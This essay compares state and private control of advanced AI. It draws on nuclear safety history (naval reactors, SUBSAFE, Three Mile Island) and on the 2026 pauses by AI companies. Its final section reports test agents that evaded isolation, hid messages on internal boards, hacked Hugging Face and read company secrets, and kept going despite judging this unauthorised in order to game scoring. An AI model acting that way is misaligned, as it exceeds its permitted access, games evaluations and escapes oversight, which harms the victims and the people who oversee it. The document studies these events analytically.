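But companies keep secrets too. When Davidson and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, no law required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. They note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A delay like that would matter much more if AI research sped up. Bostrom adds that some AI companies have reasons to avoid the stock market, including its disclosure requirements and whistleblower rules. The private sector's advantage is therefore smaller for the newest models than for those already on sale.

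### Would a private project alarm other countries less?

Rivals would probably see a national project as a bid for decisive advantage, and Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up its own work.

Bostrom's alternative, which he calls open global investment, would let private investors and governments around the world, including US rivals, buy shares in the companies building AGI. He suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20%. Some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and the companies could restrict the shares with more votes to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The host government could still regulate the companies and block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise them.

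Foreign investors might not believe that promise, so Bostrom proposes ways to deter a breach. The company could put some data centres abroad. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If the US government seized the company, the other countries could jointly shut those data centres down by withholding their messages.

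The shares are supposed to give other countries a reason to want the project to succeed. China would get nothing from a successful American state project, and might have to live with whatever advantage it gave the United States. As a shareholder in a private company, China would receive some of the profits and have some say in decisions. Wealthy and politically powerful Chinese investors would also lose money if their government sabotaged the company.

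Bostrom thinks his model would also be fairer, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans had equal shares in the project and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is only a modest improvement. Poor people would still have very little influence.

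The larger problem is military, because dividends would not protect China from an American cyberattack, and the United States could still refuse to sell it the best models. Bostrom accepts that his plan wouldn't currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, but he thinks it might make them less desperate to win. He also thinks a nationalised project or a company closed to foreign investors would give them even more reason to compete. But a government that restricts its own suppliers' power to disable military systems is unlikely to give foreign states the power to switch off American data centres.

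In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He argues it could be safer and less adversarial than projects run by big technology companies or a single state. Access to advanced chips would encourage countries to join. The partnership would start with a pilot and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Until then, China might see it as a larger version of an American national project.

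### A few companies can also become too powerful

All five arguments are weaker if the private sector consists of a few companies that the government can't control. Davidson and colleagues report that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Rising costs may reduce the number of frontier developers further. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might not need a coup, since it could grow faster than the rest of the economy and legally buy control of most of the economy's resources.

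Companies can also use fear of foreign competition to influence the government. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a US-China race a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because it wins them government support. Technology executives warned Trump about foreign competition before he dropped his stricter review order in May 2026. If companies can weaken rules this way, the government's power to regulate them provides less protection than it appears to.

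Nationalisation would not solve this problem, because it would put the same technology under one organisation that also had an army. Tighter regulation would address the problem more directly. Belfield notes that regulators need to watch only about five to ten of the world's biggest companies, whose data centres are large and easy to find. This concentration makes the companies powerful, but it could also make them easier to supervise if the government were willing.

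Reason argues that people shouldn't trust either companies or governments with their liberties indefinitely, and wants developers to train models to respect freedom. That could help, but whoever controls a model may be able to retrain it. Davidson and colleagues warn that technical staff could remove a model's safeguards this way.

### Would AI researchers work for the military?

A state project would need researchers who now work for companies, and some might refuse to join. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz and Dafoe, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Facebook and Chinese technology companies.

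Researchers might take a job despite their distrust, and the survey predates ChatGPT and the large Pentagon contracts that followed. But losing even a few experienced safety researchers could matter. The strict vetting and limits on leaving that Aschenbrenner proposes would make recruitment even harder. Civilian control might help, and so might leaving the researchers in their companies under tighter security. The problem would shrink if AI systems took over most of the research, but then fewer people could refuse a dangerous order.

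### Whom does the public trust?

The American public viewed the military more favourably than the researchers did. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They found that 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. A military project might therefore have been more popular with voters than with the people it needed to hire.

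Recent polls show that Americans want the government to do more about AI, but they don't establish who should build it. People may want a government to regulate AI without trusting the current one to develop it. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either major party was better on the issue.

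Public ownership also has support. In a July survey, 69% of respondents favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) appears to cover the same survey but describes the respondents as US employees, so the figure may not represent all adults. Supporting a wealth fund is also different from wanting the government to run the laboratories, since a fund could collect dividends without deciding how companies train or test their models.

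## What do earlier dangerous technologies show about state and private safety?

States and companies have both run nuclear reactors, and the armed forces of rival countries have run similar reactors with very different results. No earlier technology closely resembles AI, but these cases at least show what happened, not just what incentives would predict. They give little support to the view that one kind of owner is safer, and it seems to matter more whether someone who understands the technology can stop the work.

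### The US Navy's reactors

The best evidence for military control comes from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, which builds and runs reactors for American warships. Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and led it until 1982. The programme's 2025 handbook reports that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, a military news item, gives totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). By April 2026 the ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

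These are mostly the programme's own figures, though it says that surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and by state and local governments support its environmental claims. The Navy's record is excellent, but it doesn't prove that naval reactors are safer than commercial ones. If severe accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, *T* reactor-years without one show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*T*. For the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years, that is one accident in roughly 2,600 reactor-years. American commercial reactors have had one serious core meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors had a true rate of one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years, they would still have had about a 15% chance of avoiding one until now.

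Admiral Skip Bowman, then the programme's director, described its practices to Congress in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, he says that engineers work out which solutions are technically acceptable before anyone considers cost or schedule. If staff disagree, they present both sides to the director, who gives the minority view the same weight as the majority's. One named person is responsible for each decision. The director serves for eight years, must have a technical background, and personally interviews every officer who wants to join. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, confirms that the current director still does these interviews.

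The reactor's design also contributes to safety. Rickover's team tried reactors cooled by pressurised water and by liquid metal, and kept the water design after experience at sea. In a pressurised-water reactor, hotter water becomes less dense and slows down fewer neutrons. Slow neutrons sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction weakens as the water heats up. The reactor therefore tends to stabilise itself before an operator acts.

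Although the Navy is in charge, companies do much of the work. Private shipyards build all the nuclear-powered ships, private suppliers make the main components, and a contractor operates the government's laboratories. Bowman thinks the government must keep enough expertise of its own to be a demanding customer. The programme thus combines military control with private production, which makes it closer to Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture than to an army laboratory.

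Naval Reactors complicates the view that independent regulation is the key to safety, because its director both sets and enforces the safety standards for naval reactors. Bowman also prefers not to rely on a separate safety department, because he wants every engineer to treat safety as part of the job. However, he keeps a small group of full-time safety analysts to check that the staff are not getting used to dangerous shortcuts.

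### How SUBSAFE separates safety from the schedule

The Navy took a different approach to the rest of the submarine after USS Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. According to Sullivan (2003), *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed, the engine room flooded, and spray caused short circuits, which shut down the reactor and cut off propulsion. It thinks ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface.

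The shipyard had tested 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel, and found 14% of those tested to be substandard. If the others were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. Thresher also shows that a safety record depends on what counts as an accident. Naval Reactors can truthfully say that it has never had a reactor accident, although losing the reactor's power probably helped to sink the submarine.

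Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies submarines as watertight and able to recover from flooding. The Navy will not certify a submarine without workers' signed records of materials, welds and tests, however good the work was. One office sets the technical requirements, a second manages the submarine's cost and schedule, and a third audits safety. Each can stop certification until the others have resolved a problem, so the manager who has to deliver the submarine on time can't waive a technical requirement alone.

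The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the naval command responsible for the programme, reports that no certified submarine has ever been lost. But SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the improvement. The Navy lost only three submarines, including Thresher, between the end of the Second World War and 1963, so the loss rate had already fallen by about half.

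SUBSAFE also deteriorated while its record was still good. In the mid-1980s, after a series of incidents, senior engineers reviewed the programme and found that past success had made staff complacent. They had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up the independent safety office in 1985, more than 20 years after the programme began, and its audits helped expose the problem.

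### Other state programmes with worse records

The Soviet navy ran nuclear submarines under military control too, and reactor accidents killed many of its sailors. To catch up with the United States, the Soviet Union hurried the missile submarine K-19 into service without a backup cooling system for its reactors. When one reactor lost its coolant in July 1961, crew members built a makeshift system in intense radiation, and eight of them died within weeks. In 1968 the liquid-metal reactor on another submarine, K-27, failed and nine men died. In 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor lid incorrectly and set off a chain reaction, and the resulting explosion killed ten people.

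The Soviet authorities kept such accidents secret, which made it harder for other crews and designers to learn from them. Journalists and opposition politicians couldn't force an inquiry as Congress did after Thresher. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recall in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped to found nuclear risk analysis, thought autocratic governments and military organisations pay more attention to risks to the regime than to risks to individuals. The American navy was also a military organisation competing with a rival, but it answered to a legislature and a free press. It also drew on richer and better-equipped industries, so politics can't explain the whole difference.

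Results also varied within the United States armed forces. In January 1961, while Rickover's engineers were working for the Navy, a small experimental Army reactor in Idaho called SL-1 exploded during maintenance and killed its three operators. Its design let a single control rod start a runaway reaction if someone pulled it out too far by hand.

NASA, a civilian agency, lost 14 astronauts and two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' seals from working. Managers at the company and NASA went ahead anyway. Before it lost Columbia, NASA knew that the Navy managed safety differently. Its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), finished six weeks before the accident, compares the two organisations and notes that an organisation independent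 of programme management also checks whether the Navy's submarines meet requirements. Five months after the accident, NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) suggested giving independent technical and safety organisations a greater role in critical decisions. The board that investigated the accident also called for an independent technical authority.

### Nuclear weapons accidents and two theories of safety

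The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but some came close. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to detonate. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

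Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* tests two theories against the history of nuclear weapons. The more optimistic one, the theory of "high-reliability organisations", came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a private electricity company with a nuclear plant, all of which did dangerous work with few serious failures. They thought an organisation could do this if its leaders put safety first, it had backups for people and equipment, its staff trained constantly and could act on their own judgment, and it learned from mistakes. Because the organisations they studied were military, civilian government and private, the theory doesn't imply that any one kind of owner is safer.

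The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Three Mile Island was his main example. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and reduced the emergency cooling. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

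Sagan expected nuclear weapons to support the optimists' case, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. But he found a long series of close calls, some caused by safety measures. In the 1960s the Air Force kept an armed B-52 flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in America could have lost contact with both the base and the aircraft, just as they would in a real attack.

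He also explains why the armed forces didn't learn more from such events. Officers who reported a mistake risked their careers, and commanders had an interest in describing a close call as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy kept the details from outside experts, and sometimes from other parts of the military. Strict discipline can also hinder learning if loyalty to the unit discourages people from reporting problems. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to persuade the armed forces to fit older bombs with better safety devices.

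Supporters of the reliability theory can reply that no American weapon has ever exploded by accident. Sagan would call some of that luck. The record can't settle the dispute, because a moderately safe organisation could, with luck, have the same record as a very safe one. But Sagan's explanation of why organisations fail to learn doesn't depend on how much was luck, and the Soviet submarine accidents fit it well.

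### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, to take over from the Manhattan Project. A 1954 law allowed companies to own reactors and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the nuclear power industry and protecting the public from it. These two jobs could conflict, because strict safety rules would make reactors slower and more expensive to build.

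The conflict became public in the early 1970s, when the commission held hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor if it loses its water. Some of the commission's experts doubted that the systems would work, and said their superiors had discouraged them from raising the problem. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split its work between two agencies. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

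Naval Reactors and the nuclear weapons factories stayed with the agency that did the research and built the bombs, rather than moving to the new regulator. This seems to have worked for Naval Reactors, but the weapons factories went badly wrong. In 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, a government plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

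An independent regulator didn't make private reactors safe immediately either. A reactor at Three Mile Island melted down four years after the split. The electricity companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the Navy's first nuclear submarine. The companies knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry, and poor inspection results could raise a plant's insurance costs. They adopted some of the Navy's methods without the Navy taking over their reactors.

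### Public and private owners under the same rules

Individual programmes differ in so many ways that it's hard to isolate the effect of ownership. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private American facilities that do similar work under the same environmental laws. Their sample included 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities were publicly owned. They controlled for factors including size, past violations, local incomes, and differences between states and years.

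Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking air pollution rules, and about 20% more likely to have the most serious violations. Because violations were uncommon, each difference was only about one percentage point. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water often enough. When power plants and hospitals broke the air pollution law, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine the public ones. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take other action against public facilities, but those differences could have been due to chance.

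Konisky and Teodoro think politics explains both results. A company can often pass compliance costs on to its customers, while the manager of a public facility has to persuade politicians to provide the money. Fining a public agency takes money from the public the regulator serves, and regulators can rarely close one. The EPA could hardly shut down the Navy for breaking environmental rules. Agencies also have political allies. After courts ruled against its plan for the Tellico Dam, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

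Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that public and private water systems complied about equally well. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier analysis contains several differences between the two, and that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for the different methods. But when Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, rather than only power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. They also can't rule out unmeasured differences between public and private facilities, since governments sometimes run the services that companies don't want.

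These were mostly local facilities breaking routine rules, which is very different from a catastrophe at a national laboratory. Still, the study supports one argument for private control, that governments find it easier to discipline companies than to discipline themselves. Federal facilities followed the same pattern, although there were few of them.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined whether the profit motive makes a dangerous technology less safe. Electricity companies with government-regulated prices had sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers, which sold power at market prices. According to an earlier draft (Hausman, 2011), some policymakers worried that the new owners would ignore safety to increase profits, while others expected them to manage the plants better, partly because shutdowns are expensive.

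Hausman used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in safety at the reactors that were sold and subtracts the change at those that were not. This removes any trend that affected both groups. Safety improved on various measures after the sales, and the plants also generated more electricity. Hausman notes that Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai replicated the study in 2019, and that she published a response to them.

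The study compares companies facing different financial incentives, all under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than state and private ownership. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner who sells electricity at market prices has a strong reason to avoid faults. This incentive applies much less to meltdowns, because federal law limits what the owner has to pay for one. An AI company may similarly have an incentive to fix faults that annoy customers but not to prevent a rare disaster.

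### Does independent oversight explain the record better than ownership?

The table compares the main cases by who was in charge and who could stop dangerous work.

| Case | Who controlled it | Who could stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US naval reactors | Military and civilian departments, through one director | The director, after hearing dissent; no outside licensing | No reported reactor accident |
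| SUBSAFE | Military | Separate technical, management and safety offices | No certified submarine lost |
| Soviet naval reactors | Military | The navy and its superiors, in secret | Several fatal accidents |
| Space shuttle | Civilian agency | Mainly managers who also had to meet the schedule | Two shuttles lost |
| US commercial reactors since 1975 | Mostly private companies | The companies and an independent regulator | One meltdown; later improvement |

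Military control appears in both the best and worst rows, so it can't explain the difference. Independent oversight explains it better. It is the main difference between SUBSAFE and the shuttle programme, and its absence helps to explain what went wrong at the Atomic Energy Commission and Rocky Flats.

Independent oversight doesn't fully explain safety, though. Naval Reactors enforces its own rules, and Three Mile Island had an independent regulator when its accident happened. In both Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, technically competent people can refuse to go ahead, and they keep that power when the schedule slips. Making them independent of the programme manager is one way to protect them. Rickover's way was to have a long-serving director with direct access to Congress, but that relies heavily on choosing the right person.

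These are also famous cases rather than a random sample. Safety experts write about Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE because they succeeded, and less well-known programmes may have used the same methods and failed. With so few examples, it's impossible to say how much each practice contributed to their success.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could adopt the organisational practices fairly easily, whoever owned it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals already include staff authority to stop work and a formal route for dissent. SUBSAFE's example would add signed evidence that each test took place, and its experience in the 1980s suggests that outsiders should keep checking even when nothing has gone wrong for years.

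The technical side is much harder to copy. Rickover's engineers knew why their reactor became less reactive as it heated up, and could calculate by how much. A SUBSAFE inspector can compare a weld with a written standard. But nobody can work out from an AI model's weights what it will do in every new situation. Developers mostly have to test its behaviour, and their tests may leave out the dangerous situations, so even a safety office with full power to stop a release may not know when to use it.

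Khlaaf and Myers West describe a scale for critical equipment whose strictest level allows at most one failure per 10,000 times the equipment has to work. Showing by testing alone that an AI model meets this level, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a developer might need to repeat them whenever it changed the model. Reactor engineers need less of this testing because they can also reason from physics and from the reliability of each part.

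Khlaaf and Myers West respond that people should judge an AI system's safety for a specific use, as they do with an aircraft, and that legislatures rather than AI companies should decide how much risk is acceptable. They criticise developers for replacing established safety engineering with general tests of what a model can do. Their approach makes good sense for a system that selects targets or controls machinery. It works less well for loss of control, which they regard as speculative, because a model might act outside the use engineers examined.

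AI also fits Perrow's description of a dangerous system quite well. Models can interact with software, people and other models in ways that nobody planned, and act faster than anyone can intervene. Developers can loosen the coupling by limiting a model's access or making it wait for human approval, but the model then loses some of the speed that makes it useful, especially to an army.

Many submarine designers and senior managers have a personal stake in safety because, according to Sullivan, they routinely go to sea on the first trials. The Navy could also learn from the Thresher accident because it killed the people on board but no one else. An AI developer can study small failures in the same way, but nobody can be sure that the first major failure will be small enough to learn from.

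## How have private AI developers handled safety under competition?

In 2026, several leading AI companies had failures small enough to learn from. While OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves), agents broke into other organisations' systems. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training and held back models for safety reasons. These events show how well the companies controlled their own models and how much a company will give up voluntarily, though outsiders can check little of this.

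### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The largest case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. OpenAI gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products, but meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how both restrictions failed. In May, some agents began leaving each other messages on an internal system, and others reached the internet. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the tests.

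According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

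OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem didn't know the significance of the messages.

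Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but continued. Many already had the answer they needed, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found it. The attack didn't improve their scores.

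OpenAI doesn't say in its account that anyone kept the tests running to keep up with a rival, so this does not prove that competition caused the failure. This kind of breakdown can happen under any owner. Sagan found a similar problem in America's nuclear forces, where news of a close call often failed to reach people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They thought OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour.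 But the warnings of May and June came before the period they were asked to study, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled them.

### Intrusions by other companies' models

Three more developers soon reported intrusions of their own. The table follows the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and adds details on OpenAI from Axios.

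| Developer | Outside systems entered | When | Developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a customer of Modal Labs and a user of another service | July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency gave the April date and reported that the tests had been set up wrongly. Meta also blamed a configuration mistake, during testing by the security company Irregular. Google took about four months to disclose its cases, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

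These reports make private companies look worse than a secret programme would, because a developer that searches 141,000 test runs and publishes what it finds will seem more careless than one that never looks. Hugging Face could announce a break-in, and a newspaper could press Google for answers. If the attacking agents had belonged to a classified laboratory, the victims might never have learned whose they were. No state is known to develop frontier AI on a comparable scale, so nobody can compare the number of accidents. The companies' record shows that private developers can lose control of their agents, but not that a state would lose control less often.

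### Anthropic's pause pledge and the summer's delays

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of its main safety commitments. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2024 version already had a similar exception. This is strong evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise, because the policy made caution depend on the company's lead.

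However, companies stopped some work later in the year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also postponed Astra, its next flagship model, until September. Its post *Path to Astra* says training meant to prepare models for release stopped for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards) for several weeks.

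OpenAI stopped work again in September, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say this came "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round limits on its internet access on 20 September. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

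Still, most of these pauses followed accidents, and caution may not have been the only reason. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company facing lawsuits has a reason to pause even if its executives aren't worried about the technology. This supports the argument that governments can discipline private developers, but it also suggests the pauses were less voluntary than they look.

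### The September call to slow down

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI was progressing much faster because models had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers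 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 models could deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers could study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

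His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026).

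The evaluators got less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits the companies with letting them in but says they don't have an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That matters because the evaluators are supposed to check whether a company has really slowed down.

### The announcements of 30 November

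Amodei went further on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

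According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic began moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

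Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept moving at the same speed, six weeks would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a company can delay one training run while still speeding up overall.

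Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. It notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. It accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Its stronger objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

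Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them then. Earlier in the year, the company may have given up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said this probably lost it much of a several-month lead, but he is again the only source for that estimate.

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement and controls on the overall pace of development. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that, under the proposal, a government agency could block a model's training or use if its safeguards hadn't kept up with its capabilities, and companies would have to wait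 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Amodei would accept much more state power over companies, but he wants them to remain the developers.

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours later. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each capability threshold. They propose measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text (lower is better). OpenAI agreed to publish its own figures.

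Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and Pachocki has admitted that they are hard to compare between laboratories. The main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law.

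### Would regulation protect the companies that asked for it?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's warnings serve its business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win rules that would favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that they may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

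Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only firms with large legal teams could cope with the rules, so those firms would write the rules and shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes his other objection, that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down. This second objection is the stronger one and resembles the worry about concentrated power in a state project.

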